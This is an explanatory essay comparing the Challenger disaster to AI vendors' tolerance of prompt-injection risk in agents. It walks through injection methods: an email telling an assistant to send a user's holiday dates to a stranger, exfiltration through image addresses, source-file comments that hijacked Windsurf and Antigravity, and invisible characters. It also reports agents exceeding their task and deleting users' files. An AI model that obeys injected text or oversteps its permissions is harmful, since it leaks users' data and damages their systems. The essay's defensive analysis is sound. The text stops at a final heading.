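# Normalization of deviance in AI agents: the security researchers' warning about prompt injection

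## What is normalization of deviance, and why are AI agents open to prompt injection?

Normalization of deviance happens when an organisation gradually comes to treat a departure from its safety standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged 2016) to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with seals it knew to be faulty. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that a language model reads and then treats as instructions. It matters most for AI agents, language models that use tools in a loop to reach a goal, because an agent can act on what it has read. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to the companies that build such agents, and the software developer Simon Willison took up the argument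 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025).

### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the joints between the segments against the burning gas inside. Every joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

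In 1977, before the shuttle had flown, a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. In January 1978, a NASA memo called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The shuttle returned safely, and nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the third flight.

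Over the next four years NASA and Thiokol kept flying and worked out how much erosion a ring could stand. At a review in March 1984, NASA's Marshall centre, which was in charge of the boosters, put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so the flight went ahead on a margin of about five per cent. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas also eroded the backup ring. This led to a formal constraint on launching, which Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived for six flights in a row.

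The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). In it he rejected officials' claim that the rings had "a safety factor of three". Officials based this on the erosion on an earlier flight, which went only a third of the way through the ring's radius, while in tests a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman argued that if a bridge is built for a certain load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers never meant the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood why it was worse on some flights than on others, so one safe return was poor evidence about the next flight, and Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette.

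He found the same decline in standards in the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters. NASA originally required sample parts to run without failure for twice as long as the time it would certify. But for one set of turbine blades, it eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds, the same running time at which inspectors had already found cracks.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted far colder weather at the launch site than on any earlier flight. Thirty-four engineers and managers at three sites joined a teleconference, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest launch so far. Marshall's managers objected strongly. One said he was "appalled", and Mulloy, in Vaughan's account, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol then muted its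 line for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again without success, and a senior executive told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund then sided with the other managers, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

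Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time they had to show that it was not. Lund said much the same: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." They couldn't prove it, and when someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no figures to give.

The figures did exist, though. That night the managers compared only the flights with ring damage, which showed no visible link between damage and temperature. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on three of the twenty flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

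### Why Vaughan called it a mistake

Vaughan at first expected to explain all this as calculated risk-taking, in which people knowingly break a safety norm because the expected gain seems to outweigh the risk. That explanation seemed natural because NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a craft that would largely pay for itself by flying often, and delays cost money. "This appeared to be a typical case of misconduct," she told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

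Vaughan changed her mind after working through interviews and more than 200,000 pages of documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she found that the actions the commission had treated as rule violations conformed to NASA's rules. The managers had not hidden the seal problem or skipped a review. Each time a ring came back damaged, the engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk, then analysed it, fixed what looked like the local cause and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Every step seemed reasonable to the people taking it, and Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

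Did the insiders really believe the launch was safe? Vaughan writes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more ring damage but no catastrophe. The paper trail is less tidy than that. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing that a failed joint could mean "a catastrophe of the highest order", and by December another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, was telling colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had a fix. So belief in the seals was never uniform, and Vaughan allows for unsettled disputes inside the group. Better support for her reading comes from Lund, who testified that he did not realise until days afterwards that the burden of proof had flipped. Someone coolly trading safety against schedule would presumably have noticed. (Lund was also a man explaining himself to a commission of inquiry, so his word is worth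 something less than a memo from the time.)

Vaughan and the Presidential Commission both describe past success leading to the next approval, but they seem to disagree over Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Feynman was judging that logic, while Vaughan was describing how the decision felt from inside. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," she writes in a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineering analysis, together with the flights that followed, had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

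Vaughan's explanation has three parts. The work group had its own culture, in which people expected some damage because the shuttle was a new, reusable design. Most flights had no ring damage, and the damage that did occur seemed random, so each case looked like a separate small problem. The group also worked within what she calls the culture of production, a mix of engineering rigour, cost and schedule pressure, and attention to procedure. Schedule pressure influenced engineers as well as managers, mostly without their consciously considering it. Following every rule reassured them that they had the right answer.

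The remaining part is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour in a large organisation keeps people from seeing what others know. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers depended on each work group to tell them about its own. In one example from the commission's report, Thiokol flagged temperature as a concern in an 18-page analysis after the cold flight of January 1985. By the top-level review, the analysis had shrunk to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

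In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) condense this to production pressure, false assurance from prior success and structural secrecy, and add the erosion of independent oversight. Vaughan's 1998 paper does not count false assurance as a separate factor, but their term fairly describes what happened inside the work group as the flights kept returning.

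The right remedy depends on whether Vaughan's account or calculated risk-taking better explains what happened. Fines and prosecutions can deter people who know they are breaking a rule, but have much less effect on people who think they are following one. Vaughan therefore recommends measures such as frequent visits from regulators and goals that match an organisation's resources.

A second case came in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of NASA's shuttle Columbia at launch and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, which gave NASA time to step in, but it did not. "We were comfortable with it," the programme manager said, and Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls her astonishment at hearing it. Vaughan wrote of both accidents that technical experts had "defined risk away". Because Columbia involved the same agency and the same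 kind of craft as the first case, it can't show how widely the idea applies.

The programmer Dan Luu applied the idea to software in his 2015 essay *Normalization of deviance*. He wrote that he had never seen the term used in software, though he had plenty of examples from companies he knew. One was a widely used tool that re-runs an unreliable test several times and reports a pass if any single run passes. He also cited a medical case in which operating-room staff had silenced their alarms indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed them, and so missed that a patient's ventilator was off. Luu uses the term more loosely than Vaughan does. Several of the engineers in his examples knew the rule and skipped it because they were sure that nothing could go wrong, whereas people at NASA followed the rules.

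### One stream of text

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the task involves. The model then produces whatever text its training makes likely to come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give a document less authority than a user, but this learned tendency can fail. Nothing in the model's construction stops a sentence in a document from steering the output just as a sentence from the user would.

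Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms that asked for a name, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets a name as a command. Language models, as companies now build them, have no separate channel for data. They are useful largely because they interpret whatever text they get.

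With a simple chatbot, the harm may stop at a strange answer, but an agent can also act through tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a mailbox or open a web page. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Text from an outsider can therefore enter at one step and shape the agent's action at the next. An attacker can place such text in a web page, email or file that the agent opens, without access to the user's machine. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

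Suppose Anna asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the day's messages. One of them, from a stranger, announces a neighbourhood book sale and ends with an instruction for any AI assistant handling the message to look up the dates of Anna's next holiday and email them to the sender. The assistant has to open the message to summarise it, which puts the stranger's instruction in the same sequence of text as Anna's request. If the model treats the instruction as part of the job, it searches the mailbox for "holiday" and then emails the dates to the stranger. Anna gets her summary and may never see the email in her sent folder.

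This kind of theft is possible only when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

If the assistant's mailbox holds only the book-sale message, the injection may still work, but there are no holiday dates to find. If the assistant can read only text that Anna wrote herself, the stranger's line never reaches the model. If the mailbox stays as it is but the assistant has no way to send data out, the model may still look for the dates, but only Anna will see them. This last option is usually the realistic one for a mail assistant, since an assistant that can't read mail from other people is not much use. It takes some care, because data can leave in less obvious ways than through a send button. If the summary can display images from the web,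 an injected line can cause the assistant to include an image whose address contains the holiday dates, and the attacker's server receives them when the image loads.

Breaking up the trifecta protects secrets, but it does not protect everything else an agent can reach. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete Anna's mail if it has a delete tool. Coding agents, which write and run software, are especially exposed because they often have the whole trifecta during normal work. They can open files that contain passwords, read web pages and other people's code, and run commands that can connect to the internet.

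The oldest safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for the user to approve an agent's next action before it runs. If Anna read the prompt, she would see an email addressed to someone she has never heard of and could refuse it. Bypass mode, also called YOLO mode (for "you only live once"), turns these prompts off. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions instead of the user.

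A sandbox is an isolated environment with fixed rules that limit which files and networks an agent can reach. The rules apply whether or not an injection has worked, and they do not depend on anyone's judgement in the moment. Someone still has to choose them well, though. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to connect to a public code-sharing site to download a library may also be able to upload a password there.

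## What do Rehberger and Willison argue, and does the Challenger comparison fit?

Rehberger published his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on 4 December 2025. He starts from the rule that developers should treat everything a language model produces as untrusted, because the model can be wrong and outsiders can steer it. Important controls therefore have to be in ordinary software that checks the model's output before acting on it.

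Rehberger then describes how companies come to break that rule. Vendors let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences, such as running a command or sending a message. Most of the time this goes well, and vendors and their customers then relax or drop their oversight because "it worked last time", as a passage quoted by Willison puts it. Rehberger concludes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

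Rehberger considers two kinds of harm: errors, in which the model misreads a task or calls a tool it should have left alone, and attacks, in which someone plants instructions for the model to find. The same missing controls expose users to both, but a good record is much better evidence of safety from errors than from attacks. If an agent has handled thousands of routine tasks without deleting the wrong file, that is evidence about how it will handle the next routine task, but hardly any evidence about how it will handle a document written to hijack it. Rehberger also considers a backdoor, in which an attacker tampers with a model so that it builds up a clean record by behaving normally until some trigger appears.

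In *Windsurf MCP Integration*, an August 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's phrase to users, who see so many permission prompts that they learn to click "approve" without reading them. His December essay is more concerned with vendors, who decide what an agent may do before any user is involved.

### The five products

The oldest of Rehberger's five examples is Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. Users can connect such agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. Rehberger found that Windsurf ran every MCP tool call without asking the user and had no setting to change this. To demonstrate the danger, he put instructions in a comment in a source code file. When the agent reviewed the file, it followed the instructions, fetched the latest message from a private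 channel in the chat program Slack and posted it to a public channel. Rehberger reported the problem on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report within days, but he heard nothing more until he began publishing his findings. The chief executive then contacted him to say that fixes were on the way.

The default has since changed. Cognition, the company behind the editor, renamed it in June 2026, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*. Its newer agent, "unlike Cascade", asks for approval before it calls any MCP tool, according to Cognition's *Devin Local Agent*. Users can still avoid these requests by choosing a permission mode that Cognition's *Commands & Flags* lists as "dangerous", also called "yolo" or "bypass".

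Google released its code editor Antigravity in November 2025. Google had built it on Windsurf's code, which it had licensed for some $2.4 billion, so Rehberger checked whether the flaws he had reported in May were still there. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* showed that they were. Antigravity ran MCP tools without approval, and by default its model decided whether a command was safe to run. Models often refuse to download and run a stranger's script, but Rehberger regards such refusals as suggestions rather than a security boundary, and he got past them with both Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. He could also write the instructions in characters that do not show on screen, so a programmer reviewing the file would see nothing wrong.

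Google began listing these problems publicly only after researchers started reporting them. Willison noted that the list covered both data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Because Google classed them as known issues it was working to fix, researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them. Antigravity now seems to be stricter. In an undated forum post, *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user complains that it asks for approval every time the agent calls a harmless logging tool. Antigravity also has a Secure Mode, but CyberScoop reported that a security company found a way to bypass it. Google patched the flaw in February 2026.

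Antigravity inherited its flaws from Windsurf, so the two products are closer to one example than to two, but it is the best example Rehberger has. He had published Windsurf's flaws in August, and Google still shipped Antigravity with many of them in November. Rehberger could not tell from outside why this happened, but guessed that the launch had surprised Google's security team. If he is right, the cause was something like Vaughan's structural secrecy, and the flaws could have shipped without anyone deciding that the danger was acceptable.

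Anthropic's case is different because the company knew about the weakness in its feature before releasing it. The feature lets its assistant Claude write and run code to produce spreadsheets and other files. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* tells users that an attacker could hide instructions in a file or website and trick Claude into sending their data to "malicious third parties". It advises them to "monitor Claude while using the feature" and to stop it if it does anything unexpected. Anthropic had found the weakness in its own testing, according to *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*. eSecurity Planet's *Claude’s File Feature Poses Security Risks* reports that Willison thought the advice to monitor Claude was unfair to users.

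Besides relying on monitoring, Anthropic uses a classifier that looks for injected instructions and halts the task when it finds them. Users can also switch off the feature's network access, which removes one part of the lethal trifecta unless data can still leave through MCP connections. The warning was still in place in May 2026, when the feature was on by default. Automatic approval is the default in a newer product, the Cowork side panel, where Claude screens its own actions. Anthropic still asks users there to watch for suspicious behaviour.

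Microsoft's warning is the most alarming of the five. In *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which covers agents that work inside Windows, Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document could override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". But the feature was a preview for volunteer testers. It was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and each agent had an account separate from the user's. In early versions, turning it on let agents read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. Microsoft updated its page on 5 December, the day after Rehberger's essay and presumably too soon to be a reply to it. Newer versions ask for consent before an agent opens those folders. This is much like a cautious release, so the example gives Rehberger's argument little support.

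Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, supports the argument even less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised businesses to be careful about using it with "regulated, confidential, or production data", then listed missing features, most of them certifications, audit logs and administrator controls. The list does not include prompt injection. Still, it is a little odd that OpenAI told companies to try Atlas with low-risk data while offering it to every consumer, since consumers have bank accounts and private email. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close the browser on 9 August 2026 and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is gone.

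Normalization of deviance happens over time, so looking at five products at one moment can't show it. Vaughan could follow NASA's growing tolerance for damaged O-rings from one flight review to the next. Rehberger's examples haven't all changed in the direction he feared. Windsurf, Antigravity and Windows now ask for approval more often than they did, while Anthropic's side panel leaves most approvals to the model.

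### What Rehberger recommends, and what Willison added

Rehberger thinks people can use agents safely if companies invest in the system around the model, with sandboxes, no more privileges than the task requires, and human oversight where the stakes are high. For MCP tools, he wants users to be able to choose whether each tool is disabled, runs automatically or needs approval. As a compromise, he suggests letting tools that only read data run automatically and requiring approval for destructive ones, though he points out that even a read-only tool can leak data.

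Rehberger concedes on his blog, Embrace The Red, that permission prompts are annoying and often worked badly in older software. He still considers human approval of the most consequential actions the best mitigation available, which is hard to reconcile with his own point about users who click without reading. He doesn't criticize every vendor equally, and in his post on Antigravity he names several coding agents with better security records, including Claude Code and Google's own Gemini CLI.

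In his response on 10 December 2025, Willison wrote that he had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection without "headline-grabbing examples" of real economic harm. Vaughan's concept seemed to him directly relevant, since each month without such an example makes the unsafe design look more normal.

The quiet may also be because the danger is smaller than Rehberger and Willison believe. Counting uneventful months can't easily show which explanation is right. Feynman judged the shuttle by its damage rather than its safe returns, and that approach is more useful here. Rehberger's demonstrations are evidence of that kind. In one of them, text in a source file caused Antigravity to download and run a script, which was a design failure even though the script only opened a calculator.

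### Drift or calculated risk?

The comparison is weakest on the point that mattered most to Vaughan. She rejected calculated risk-taking as an explanation because NASA's managers believed the launch was safe. A company that warns its customers about data theft knows its product is vulnerable, and releases it anyway because the benefits seem to outweigh the risk. Judging by Vaughan's text, this looks like the calculated risk-taking she ruled out at NASA.

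Rehberger answers that shipping with the warning is itself the drift. On this view, a known way to steal customers' data should delay a release, but the industry has come to treat it as something to mention on a support page.

NASA's history lends this some support, because NASA also put its problem in writing, in the launch constraint that it kept waiving. People can document a danger and still sincerely believe they have it under control. But NASA kept the launch decision to itself, whereas a vendor's warning leaves part of the judgement to users, who know far less about the system than the vendor does. That seems more like passing on a risk than self-deception.

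In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues responded to a version of this objection. They grant that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA was at a comparable stage, and that for some of them talking about safety is "part of the commercial identity". They reply that awareness does not stop normalization while the organisational pressures behind it remain, but admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

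To verify it, someone would need to know what people at the companies believed when they approved a release. Vaughan had NASA's internal documents and long interviews, and outsiders have nothing comparable for Antigravity or Claude. The answer may well differ between companies. Anthropic's warning looks deliberate, while Google's inherited flaws look more like an oversight.

Vaughan's point about remedies applies here too. If a vendor has weighed the risk and accepted it, liability for losses or customers' refusal to buy would change its calculation. If its staff sincerely think the product is safe enough, the company needs people who can force it to reassess the risk. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that can halt a release and can't be overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer every safety objection in writing and to release products in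 stages, with new evidence of safety required at each stage. The sandboxes and narrow privileges Rehberger recommends would protect users in either case, but a company has to decide to pay for them.

### Is there a standard to deviate from?

At NASA, any erosion of the O-rings was a departure from the design. It is less clear what AI agents are departing from. Barkett and colleagues note that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, and otherwise deviant practices "simply become the standard". They think this makes the danger worse. It also makes "deviance" a less fitting word, because an industry can't drift away from a norm it never had, and the agent industry may just be immature.

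Rehberger can reply that the norm predates AI agents. Programmers learned from attacks on databases to keep untrusted text away from anything that executes commands, and his rule about model output extends that lesson. Companies have also set their own standards. Microsoft, for example, says one of its goals for agents in Windows is that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". The early versions fell short of that goal because a single switch gave agents access to six folders.

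However, the older norm does not apply neatly to agents. A database can do its job without ever treating a customer's name as a command, but an agent has to act on the output of a model that has read untrusted text. Security specialists can agree that this output needs checking and still disagree about how much checking is enough. One possible standard is to ask before every action, another is to set fixed limits on what the agent can reach, and a vendor may meet one without meeting the other.

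### When the danger adapts

Another objection also comes from Vaughan's own case, in which nobody was trying to break the seals. Cold affects a rubber ring the same way whatever anyone intends, but an attacker whose first wording fails can try another, and can wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), named after the "observe, orient, decide, act" model of decision-making that comes from fighter pilots, warns that an agent's adversaries are "literally providing the observations". There is no simple way to shut them out, because an agent has to read untrusted sources to be useful.

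Past success is therefore even poorer evidence of safety for agents than it was for the shuttle, so on this point the Challenger comparison, if anything, understates the problem. Each shuttle flight tested the same physical process that would act on the next one, and the Presidential Commission could identify the effect of temperature from two dozen flights. A year of agent runs without incident tests only the attacks that people attempted. If somebody publishes a technique that works, the risk can jump in a day, and attackers can then use the same text against thousands of users.

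The Challenger comparison may mislead readers about the form the harm will take, though. Challenger was a single, highly visible disaster, whereas prompt injection could cause many small thefts, some of which the victims never notice. An industry expecting one large disaster might overlook these losses as they happen. Vendors can also patch software far faster than NASA could redesign a booster.

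Barkett and colleagues raise a different problem with the analogy. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI's odd behaviour is a warning sign at all. This objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for prompt injection, because a researcher can write an attack, run it and film the result, as Rehberger did.

### A test for drift

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's concept to the laboratories that build the most capable models, a broader subject than prompt injection, and do not cite Rehberger or Willison. They draw comparisons with Challenger and two other disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partially melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the company had let flight software rely on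 a single sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

They find that commercial and national rivalry makes safety work look like an obstacle in the AI laboratories. Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Several safety researchers have left, saying that their employers put products ahead of safety. The laboratories also write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

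Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three historical cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly, since all three ended in disaster. They also acknowledge that recent staff departures and revised safety policies fit normalization but could also fit organisations that are "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

To tell learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose collecting every version of each laboratory's safety policy, recording whether each revision made it stricter or looser, and comparing the revision dates with those of safety findings and competitors' moves. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for action should become more precise or more demanding. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let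 a company relax its rules when a rival does so should become more entrenched. The earlier versions are public, so someone could do this study now, but Barkett and colleagues only propose it.

They call it a partial test, and it would leave some cases hard to judge. A new finding and a rival's product can appear in the same month, and a company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule did no good. Even Windsurf's new default is ambiguous. Windsurf became stricter after Rehberger published a flaw, as a learning organisation would, but by his account most of its competitors already let users set permissions for each tool, so it also had a commercial reason to make the change.

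## Have people lowered their guard, and has the predicted disaster happened?

Anthropic can see how its customers use Claude Code, so it has the best evidence on how people supervise coding agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rise was gradual, and Anthropic's researchers took it as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust".

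This rise is what we would expect if Rehberger is right, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped Claude partway through its work in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) People who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. The researchers concluded that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

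The rise in interruptions is more reassuring about the quality of the work than about security. Part of it may occur because users who have turned approval off can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspicion of an attack is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Users also interrupt only after they notice something, and an injected command can send a password to a stranger in a second.

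The researchers point out other limits. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may just be changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who tried the tool and left.

Some of the trust seems earned. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people supervise complex work less closely. In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds, though it also found that only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

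### Approvals and bypass mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either number, so the difference may not reflect a change in users' behaviour.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 out of 100 prompts are harmless, a careful reader would approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to refuse some things. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a request to run a routine command. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, since most of them approved a dangerous command.

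Many users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Some 62% of users had at some point either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules for letting such commands through. Many of those rules approved every program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. (The 25% is not a fall from February's 40%, since the earlier figure covered only experienced users and measured something slightly different.)

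Anthropic calls bypass mode "unsafe in most situations", and the command that turns it on contains the word "dangerously". So these users are departing from the vendor's explicit standard.

The figures don't show why programmers use bypass mode. One may use it inside a sandbox that holds nothing worth stealing, which is a sensible choice. Another may be taking a calculated risk to save time, and a third may have drifted into thinking the practice is safe, as Vaughan describes. All three would look the same in Anthropic's data, and its 25% figure doesn't separate sandboxed sessions from those on a laptop full of passwords.

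Anthropic has described its users' oversight differently at different times. In February, its researchers wrote that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". In August, when it was replacing permission prompts with auto mode for most individual customers, it suggested that many users were clicking through the prompts "reflexively". Both could be true, since a person can approve prompts without thinking and still step in when the work goes wrong. But by August, Anthropic had a reason to emphasize how badly the prompts worked.

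### Willison's own habits

Willison has described his reasoning, which usage data can't capture, as well as his behaviour. In *2025*, his review of the year, Willison (2025) wrote that he runs agents in bypass mode "all the time" despite being "deeply aware of the risks involved". He added that it hadn't burned him yet, "and that's the problem".

Much of this is calculated risk-taking, which gets him an agent that feels to him like "a completely different product", but some of it is drift. A week later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) described his reaction each time he runs an agent this way and his computer is unharmed: "I'm like, 'oh, it's fine'." He had promoted Rehberger's essay only a month earlier, so knowing about normalization of deviance doesn't seem to protect people much against it.

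In June 2026 Willison asked Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, and walked away from his computer. When he came back, the model was opening browser windows. It had written its own tool for taking screenshots, and it later set up a small web server to collect measurements. The fix turned out to be two lines long. Nothing bad happened, but he was alarmed by how much the agent could do if it were following an attacker's instructions. Under the heading "I really need to lock this thing down", he wrote that running coding agents outside a sandbox had "always been a bad idea".

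His standards for checking code have changed too. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, published in May, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people will depend on. He compared this to using a service built by another team in a large company, whose code he wouldn't read either. The comparison made him uneasy because a human team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not. He saw "an element of the normalization of deviance" in his own behaviour. A critical essay, *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, compares this post with his "golden rule" from about a year earlier, that he would not commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. By around the end of August his unease seems to have faded, and he wrote that reading every line "has never been the most effective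 way" to check a change.

That looks like a lowered standard, but he may also have learned something. A long run of correct code is evidence that the next routine piece will be correct, and good automated tests may catch more mistakes than a tired reader. Bypass mode is harder to defend on these grounds, given Rehberger's distinction between errors and attacks.

### The forecast

In January, Willison wrote that "we're due a Challenger disaster" in coding agent security and predicted that it would happen within a year. He expected it because so many people, himself included, let agents run with almost unlimited access to their computers. The worst version he could think of was a worm, an attack that spreads itself. An injection would take over a programmer's agent, add itself to the software packages the programmer publishes, and spread to the people who install them.

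He admitted that his record was poor. Every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack, and "every six months it doesn't happen". In an earlier interview, *AI's Security Crisis* on Screaming in the Cloud, he was "very confident" that a headline-grabbing breach would happen within six months.

On 20 May 2026, Willison wrote that "we still haven't seen" the predicted disaster. He thought Gemini Spark, a forthcoming Google assistant with access to people's email and documents, might be a top candidate to cause it if Google had not secured the assistant well. Five days later, in *Notes on Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical on AI*, Willison (2026) reported good progress on his other three forecasts for the year but did not mention this one. His most recent comment on the forecast appears to date from 8 August, after Anthropic published its test results for auto mode. He wrote that he would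 "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year".

### What happened in 2026

The closest well-documented case to the predicted disaster happened in February. Cline is a coding agent whose developers were using Claude Code to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that a prompt injection in a report's title could start a chain of steps that let an attacker publish new versions of Cline. According to Willison, the developers failed to act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised release. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their consent. People downloaded the release about 4,000 times in eight hours.

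The attack followed much of the route Willison had feared, from an injection to a package that thousands of programmers install. The release did not spread itself further and did little damage. By Feynman's standard, the Cline incident was still a serious warning. The safeguards had failed completely, and users avoided serious harm only because the attacker didn't try anything worse.

In July, Håkon Måløy showed the self-copying part in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Copilot could pick up hidden instructions from one document and copy them into the next document it helped to write, which could then pass them on again. When Willison wrote about this on 29 July, Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix but had none that covered the whole class of attack. However, Måløy's work was a demonstration, Willison mentioned no victims, and Copilot for Word is not a coding agent.

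Worms spread through programmers' packages during the year. In a personal blog post, *mini-shai-hulud*, marvel13 (2026) describes one from May that would erase a victim's home folder if the victim revoked the credentials it was watching. It resembled the attack Willison predicted, but it seems to have been a conventional worm that didn't need prompt injection. An unsigned summary, *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm*, describes another from February that used hidden prompt injections to get at passwords through people's AI assistants. If the summary is accurate, this worm is the closest match in form to the forecast. Three months later, however, Willison was still waiting for the disaster he had predicted.

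Some people also lost files in bypass mode with no attacker involved. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In July, Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying this mostly happened when people ran the company's coding agent with full access and no sandbox. The model would delete the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

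### The break-in at Hugging Face

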